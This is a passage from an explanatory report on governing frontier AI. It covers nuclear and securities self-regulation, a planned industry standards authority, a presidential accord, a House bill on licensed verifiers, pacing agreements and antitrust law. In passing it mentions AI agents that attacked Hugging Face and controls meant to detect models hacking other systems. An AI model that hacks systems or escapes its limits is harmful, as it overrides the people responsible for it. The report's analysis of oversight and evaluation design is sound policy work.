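The smaller measures are better evidence because they involve many more events, but they still do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every company joined at about the same time, so there were no plants outside INPO for comparison, and the NRC rewrote many of its own rules after the same accident. Operators also gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Money mattered as well. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that output rose by about 10% as states opened their electricity markets and fewer companies came to own more of the reactors. That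 happened mostly from the late 1990s, so it cannot explain the gains of the 1980s, when INPO was most likely to have made a difference.

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve, found that acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors had both visited while the hole was growing and missed it.

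### Capture and secrecy

The usual case for letting an industry police itself is that it knows more than the government and can act faster. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, accept this argument for AI, where most of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that sell them. But they argue that only a government can make rules binding on everyone or decide how much risk the public should bear. They also worry that a private body can weaken support for a binding law by making it look as though somebody is already in charge.

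FINRA's own past includes a well-documented case of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In the early 1990s Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar but, for many popular stocks, hardly ever used the odd eighths. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost at least $250 to the gap, when the loss might have been only $125. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing the dealers, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so. The association reorganised and gave outsiders a larger role in running it, and the balance of the present board still reflects that change.

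Public governors are a reasonable reply to the charge, although they depend on FINRA's staff for most of what they know. Another reply is that government agencies fail too. FINRA's examiners missed the enormous investment fraud run by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, but so did the SEC's, despite repeated warnings from outsiders.

Critics of INPO object that people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. A campaign group sued for INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO's defenders say that workers will admit mistakes to visiting engineers only if the admissions stay out of the newspapers. That is plausible, and the parties who matter most to a plant manager (the other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC) can learn of poor performance anyway.

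But secrecy also removes a check that worked on the brokers. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, uncovered the missing eighths by analysing price records available to outsiders. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can similarly test whether a plant graded 1 is less likely to have an accident than one graded 3. An AI body could keep its interviews confidential but publish its grades and any serious incidents after a year or two, so that researchers could check whether the grades had predicted the incidents.

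## The industry standards authority planned in 2026, and bodies licensed by the state

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which brokers have to join and a federal agency can overrule. The AI body would have no government supervisor, and the companies had not settled who would belong to it. Several scholars and members of Congress would prefer the government to license private inspectors, with the power to take the licences away. Both ideas were still plans in early December.

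### How the plan lost its supervisor

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he wanted industry to provide most of the money because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He thought it could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

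The three companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since Huang informally advises President Trump.

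The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. That gave opponents a strong position, because nothing would happen without agreement. Zuckerberg had little reason to compromise, since he thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. The three companies got around his objection by going ahead without Meta, but this also left them without the government's involvement.

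OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what other outlets have published about SAFA's design comes from The Information's article.

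### What the authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before deployment. It would also define how the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

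The last of these may matter most. Each laboratory's safety policy defines its own danger levels, so a model that counts as high-risk at one might not at another. A shared definition would be a step towards a common standard for release, although somebody would still have to check whether a model met it.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should do that checking itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models, but some members of the group think it has too few resources to do so thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional tests. Hassabis's July proposal also called for the new organisation to do its own testing. If SAFA only certifies auditors, it will be much cheaper to run but will depend on evidence from people the developers have hired.

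The scope is also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. According to 李, the group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many of the developers whose models anyone can download, though they could be included later if one of their models were capable enough.

SAFA could lose much of its benefit if one developer stays out. In the earlier example of four careful developers and a careless fifth, the total yearly risk was 13.5%. If the four join SAFA and halve their risk while the fifth stays out, the total falls only to 11.8%. Nothing suggests that Meta is the careless one, but a voluntary body can't choose which developers stay away.

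The group considered candidates from both political parties for the top jobs. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. For chair, it considered the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports that the companies had not formally contacted some of the people under consideration.

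Christiano's two positions illustrate a problem that any such body will have. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those people already have ties to a developer. FINRA handles a similar problem by giving public governors half the seats on its board. SAFA's founders have not published a plan for allocating seats, voting or resolving deadlocks among members.

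Stan notes that they also have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer that left SAFA could stay in business unless large customers, insurers or the government dealt only with members.

### A forum that already exists

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator described it as already running, but The Information gave only a target date, and the companies could still meet it.

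The three companies already belong to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a non-profit that publishes technical papers on testing and risk management, and its members have agreed to share information about security threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum does not decide whether a member may release a model.

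The people planning SAFA want a body with more authority that could take a direct part in testing. They may have preferred a new organisation because Meta belongs to the Forum and could resist joint standards from inside it, though none of them has given that reason publicly. According to 李, someone who had worked on the Forum was sceptical of the plan and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern without solving the problem. That criticism seems fair until SAFA has a power the Forum lacks.

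### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, five days after the SAFA story, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

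- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it isn't legally binding. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor. This is close to what Zuckerberg had asked for, which may be why Meta could sign it so soon after refusing to join a common standards effort.

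The Accord had no timetable for two months, until the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and they agreed on some dates (CNA, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

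The December deadline is more useful than a general promise because an outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have to choose their auditors before SAFA has said what an auditor should know. If six auditors each use a different test, favourable reports from all of them will not show which developer is safest, or whether any of them is safe enough. None of the new deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

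The Accord covers three companies outside the SAFA group, and all six have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could help spread SAFA's rules, or they could give Meta and the others a reason to say they do not need SAFA.

### A licence for the inspector

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government would not have to write every test. The government sets a required result, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it, and every developer has to buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods. If the accident rate among a regulator's clients is too high, the government can withdraw that regulator's licence.

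This works best for accidents that happen often. Suppose the target is no more than one serious accident per hundred developer-years. A private regulator with five clients collects only five developer-years of evidence a year. Even if its clients are three times as dangerous as the target allows, the chance of seeing no accident in the first year is 0.97^5, or about 86%. The government would therefore need to judge the regulator partly on its methods or on smaller incidents, as it does with nuclear plants.

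*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards, certify developers and audit them every year. Developers would join voluntarily. As an incentive, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless or deceitful.

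This protection could be worth far more to a developer than an audit costs. If the developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over misuse, the protection is worth an average of $100 million a year, compared with $20 million for a certificate at that price. But the victims of misuse may have to bear the loss themselves. If criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might have nobody to sue except the criminals. The protection also removes one of the developer's reasons to be careful, so the private body's standards have to make up for it.

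Two California bills from 2025 took up parts of these ideas. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, had much in common with Ball's framework. AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, aimed more narrowly to make auditors enrol with a state agency before doing any AI audit that state law required. The federal FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. The table compares all five designs.

| Design | Who approves and removes the overseer | What developers gain | Main guard against lenient overseers |
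|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | The government | A choice of regulator and method | The government measures results and can withdraw the licence |
| Ball's framework | A government commission | Protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse | The commission reviews each licence and can revoke it if the body ignores violations |
| SB 813, as introduced | The state attorney general (a new commission in a later version) | A defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage | The overseer loses its status if it departs from its approved plan or its methods become obsolete |
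| AB 1405 | A state agency, through enrolment | No direct benefit | Conflict-of-interest rules and a public channel for complaints about auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post | Freedom from new state rules on the same subjects | Revocation if verified models turn out to be unsafe, and repeat assessments on demand |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

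Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Larger developers must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow it. The largest must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation", which judges whether the framework is good enough. A developer is in this top tier if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

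Because a company must meet both thresholds, one that spent $30 billion on AI but had only $4 billion in revenue would not need a verifier, however capable its models were. The bill would let the new under secretary raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

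Verifiers would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any limits on that access. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not persuade a verifier to soften a draft before officials saw it. If a developer received a report on March 1, it would have to answer the recommendations by March 15. The verifier would then have a week to say whether the answer was adequate. By March 31 the developer would have to send its response to the government and publish the report, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security.

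If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier would have to file a supplement within seven days of reaching that conclusion, rather than wait for the next report. If it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The verifier's standard is harder to apply than these deadlines. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $30 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model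 passes. A second verifier who estimates the chance at 4% would expect a loss of $40 billion and fail the model. Nobody can yet measure such a chance well enough to say which verifier is right.

The verifier can recommend changes but cannot stop a model. Only the Secretary of Commerce can do that, and only when a catastrophic risk is present or impending. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The restriction therefore lapses if the secretary does nothing, which favours deployment. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have ways of making companies fix weaknesses earlier.

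The starting date has a similar weakness. A developer's duty to hire a verifier begins no sooner than a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If the under secretary licensed nobody, because of disagreement or a lack of good applicants, the duty would never begin.

### Choosing the most lenient verifier

Under the July bill, a developer picks its verifier. A developer that dislikes strict findings can look for a more lenient verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The government can deter this by threatening to revoke a verifier's licence, but how well that works depends on how many clients the verifier has.

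Suppose a verifier has n clients that all pay the same fee. If it fails one of them, that client leaves and it keeps n − 1 fees. If it passes the client anyway, it keeps all n fees unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. With a chance p of revocation, leniency brings in n(1 − p) fees on average. Leniency therefore pays whenever

p < 1/n.

A verifier with ten clients would lose money by being lenient if the chance of revocation were above 10%. With two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. A verifier with one client would not lose money by being lenient even if revocation were certain. This model is simplified, since strict verifiers do not always lose their clients and some people would refuse to sign a false report at any price. But it suggests that competition between verifiers conflicts with the threat of revocation. Only a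 handful of developers are large enough to need a verifier, so more verifiers would mean fewer clients for each and a weaker threat.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence on how to fix this. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of nearly 500 plants, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and re-check some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants also polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model, but taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the company should help in AI too.

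The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this. The under secretary could order a further assessment at any time to check an earlier result, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so it would have good reason to put bad news in writing. The bill also sets rules on conflicts of interest and asks Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. The bill would be stronger still if the government assigned the verifiers.

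*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of qualified assessors could delay developers as effectively as a ban. The writer accepts that small laboratories are outside the top tier, but worries that a growing company could reach it and then wait months to be assessed.

### What happened to the bill

The main benefit of the July version for developers was a single set of rules, because states could not have imposed new duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In its summary, Trahan's office names California's SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, among the state laws at issue. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out that law matters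 for AI governance well beyond the state.

On November 19 Trahan announced a revision that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change would take away much of what the companies stood to gain. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and its licensing terms may differ from those in the July version.

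In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised FRONTIER bill with two competing proposals from the same period. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers but requires government approval before a release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block models, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Of the three, they describe only FRONTIER as having no binding federal safety standards.

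Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what kind of AI legislation they will pursue.

### The charge of a cartel

On September 13, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks about a standards body, Aidan Gomez accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his larger rivals deciding what the guardrails should be and whose interests they should serve.

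Common standards can favour large companies even when nobody intends it, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing and auditing a model costs $20 million, a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $200 million spends 10%. The companies that write the tests also know in advance what will be in them, and may choose tests that suit how they already build and release models. Developers of open models could suffer most. They can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a standard requiring developers to be able to switch a model off would exclude them.

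The companies do not seem to have answered Gomez directly. The closest thing to a reply came two days later at a conference in San Francisco, where Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "great for our industry" to coordinate and make sure it had enough time to work safely. He said people get frightened when they suspect that some companies will not do the right thing. This explains why competitors might want common rules, but not why three of them should write the rules for everyone else. (Whether American competition law would allow it is a separate matter.)

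A better defence against the charge that SAFA would be a cartel is that it would begin with its founders' own models, whereas a cartel usually tries to restrict its competitors. Meta and many open developers were expected to be outside the first round. But SAFA could quickly come to restrict competitors too if large customers started to ask for its certificates, because Cohere would then need approval from a body that its rivals had set up and paid for.

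Exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does in its top tier, reduces the burden on new competitors but also weakens protection for the public, since a small developer can still build a dangerous model. It may be better to apply the same safety test to everyone and use a common fund to help smaller developers pay for it. Smaller developers' share of the votes also matters. Before it writes its first standard, SAFA could reserve board seats for developers such as Cohere, as FINRA does for smaller firms.

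## Agreements among developers to slow down, and competition law

In a pacing agreement, competing developers commit to slow frontier development or release until safety work catches up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the large American laboratories to slow down together, and a day later Aidan Gomez accused them of forming a cartel. A pacing agreement comes close to what American law means by a cartel, since cartels also work by getting competitors to produce less. The heads of several laboratories endorsed pacing in September 2026, but they have mostly acted on it separately, partly because of antitrust law (the American name for competition law).

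### From a letter to a plan

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused, as Felstead recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

More than 1,200 employees of the companies, including some senior executives, signed the next such letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe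 Superintelligence.

The signers asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown. OpenAI backed them in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the hesitation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting, whatever the others do. Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

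Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, and specified that pacing did not mean halting.

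His plan has three steps. First, each company lets independent evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The last step had the worst reception. Amodei set out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting incidents.

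### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI developer. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei put them first because a developer that slows down needs a way to know whether its rivals have slowed down too.

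Continuous access matters because the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart. Suppose five developers agree to work at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the others for every month it goes undetected. If a yearly audit exposes it after twelve months, it is already six months ahead. An evaluator with continuous access who notices after one month limits the lead to about two weeks.

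Evaluators may have trouble staying independent of a company they see every day. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. If the figure is right, Accenture has a strong reason to keep its client happy. The piece also objects to METR, the non-profit Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having a third party assign them, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would address the concern about Accenture better than the one about METR.

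Access also does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR reported in November that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled over the past year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence on commercial grounds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Other developers would presumably want to see that evidence before trusting a pacing agreement, but as competitors they are the people Anthropic most wants to keep it from.

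### If a model can do X

The law firm Holland & Knight illustrates the second step with a capability checkpoint, a release gate that can also stop further development. If a model can do X, its developer must meet conditions Y and Z before proceeding.

Suppose the members agree to build 100 practice networks and set the threshold at 20. A model that breaks into more than 20 of them unaided has capability X. Before going ahead with it, its developer must show that its monitoring catches at least 95% of staged attacks (Y) and that a team hired to steal the model has failed (Z). A model that breaks into 20 or fewer can go ahead without this evidence.

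The test is least reliable for models near the threshold. A model that would succeed against 25% of all such networks still has about a 15% chance of breaking into 20 or fewer in a sample of 100, and so of passing by luck. If its developer can take the test three times on fresh samples and report the best result, the chance rises to about 38%. With 1,000 networks and a threshold of 200, the same model would almost never pass a single test. The members therefore need to fix the size of the test and the number of attempts as well as the threshold, and someone inside the company has to count the attempts.

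Alaga and Schuett proposed a stricter version in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after the capability has been analysed and the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

Amodei suggested that companies could also limit what goes into a model. Holland & Knight lists these inputs as the amount of computing power used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Amodei conceded that limits on inputs might be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express. Better training methods would also weaken a compute limit, even if nobody cheated.

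By the end of November, Amodei opposed compute caps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation instead. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

He did give numbers for one limit. A model much more capable than its predecessors would not be allowed to help build the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and the agency could extend that period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

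The comparison holds up fairly well in a simple model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to build with the old model's help, and the new one makes the same work s times as fast. With a wait of w days, the total time is

T = w + (180 − w)/s.

| How much faster the new model makes the work | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

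A 90-day wait delays a developer by only 30 days when AI helps modestly with the work, but it makes each model generation take more than five times as long when AI does most of the work. However fast the new model is, the developer cannot finish its successor during the wait unless the old model was already good enough to do so.

The exemption for safety work will be hard to enforce. Better methods for finding a model's mistakes also tend to make the model more useful, so a researcher could honestly describe the same project as safety work or as capabilities work. The New Indian Express objects more fundamentally to Amodei's use of the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit. Those treaties capped missiles that satellites could count, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model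 is answering users' questions. Only somebody inside could enforce the wait, which again makes the evaluators essential.

### What the companies have done

Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It is less clear how far OpenAI has got with this. It did pause some training and its work on the next Astra model after the Hugging Face attack, but it did so before the essay and in response to its own accident.

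Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but committed his company to less. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan. Mark Zuckerberg still held that companies should police themselves.

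Anthropic has taken more steps that outsiders can check than any other developer. The table compares Amodei's proposals for a law with the company's voluntary measures, as Diario TI, Freedom Bunker and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them.

| Subject | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use of a new frontier model, as well as before release | A senior officer signs off an assessment before more powerful training runs |
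| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block the model | It works with METR and with the American and British government institutes |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Evaluators have started work |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days, with extensions | A trial period of 14 days |
| Overall pace | A power to stop training or deployment where safeguards lag behind capability | It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

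Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. In the simple model above, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back only about five days if its new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast.

The six-week delay is more substantial. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says it will grow if the safeguards are not ready in January. But Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and described it as protection against theft of the model. Amodei also gives security as one of his reasons, so the accounts are compatible. Still, a company might have delayed to protect itself without believing in pacing. Anthropic also released two new models on November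 9.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman would rely on standards that companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for the government. They suggest measuring models by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability. But a private agreement is legally riskier than a government rule, especially if the companies promise one another to stay below a certain level of capability.

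### Why safety may not be a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so the offence requires an agreement. Anthropic may delay a model for six weeks on its own, but if Anthropic and OpenAI agree to the same delay, a court can examine that agreement.

Judges examine most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, are automatically illegal, or "illegal per se". If a judge puts a pacing agreement in that group, the judge will not consider whether it improved safety.

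Developers that agree to slow down risk heavy antitrust penalties. Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses, so a $500 million loss becomes a $1.5 billion judgment. A single member of the agreement can be liable for all of it. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges in serious cases.

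Competitors have argued before that safety justifies limiting competition. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might well have improved the defence those clients received.

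An older case about cars may be closer still. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme to slow the development of pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The cases differ in that the carmakers were allegedly delaying something that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying something that might endanger it. In both, though, competitors would have agreed not to outdo one another in research.

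Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

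### The shelter for research and standards

Congress has given joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on research, requires courts to judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the venture's members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, anyone who sues over the disclosed activities can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount.

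The protection generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do. Developers could therefore use it to study safeguards together, but not to promise one another that they won't develop more powerful models.

Bodies that write standards get similar protection if they follow open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal. The companies that take part are not covered, and they can use standards to shut out competitors. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Court held that the steel company was not immune from antitrust law. AI developers who own a testing body could use it to exclude makers of open models in a similar way.

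### One agreement in three versions

Suppose five developers are worried about models that can break into company networks. They could agree on a shared test, a common condition for release, or a limit on training.

In a shared safety test, the five developers pay for a joint team to build the practice networks and publish the method. Each developer then runs the test and decides for itself what to do about the score. This is fairly safe under competition law because nobody has promised to hold anything back. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried testing each other's models by 2025, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites that exercise. The developers should still avoid discussing launch dates and prices, and it would help to let an outsider collect the scores.

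Under a common release gate, each developer promises the others that it will not release a model that breaks into more than 20 networks in testing until agreed conditions are met. This restricts output, but only for models that fail, and any company can meet the conditions on its own. A court might well apply the rule of reason, particularly if an independent tester judges every developer in the same way and newcomers can use the test. But the developers could not defend the agreement simply by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, because the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

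The details of an agreement could decide a competition case. Suppose one developer's model fails an evaluation on March 1 and another developer plans a launch for March 15. Under a simple gate, the launch can go ahead if the second model passes. Under coordinated pausing, the second developer may have to stop because its model is similar to the one that failed. Pausing protects the public better if both models share a hidden flaw, but it also means that one company's result keeps a competitor's product off the market. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be somewhat more defensible than a joint agreement, though he notes that the effect on competition is similar.

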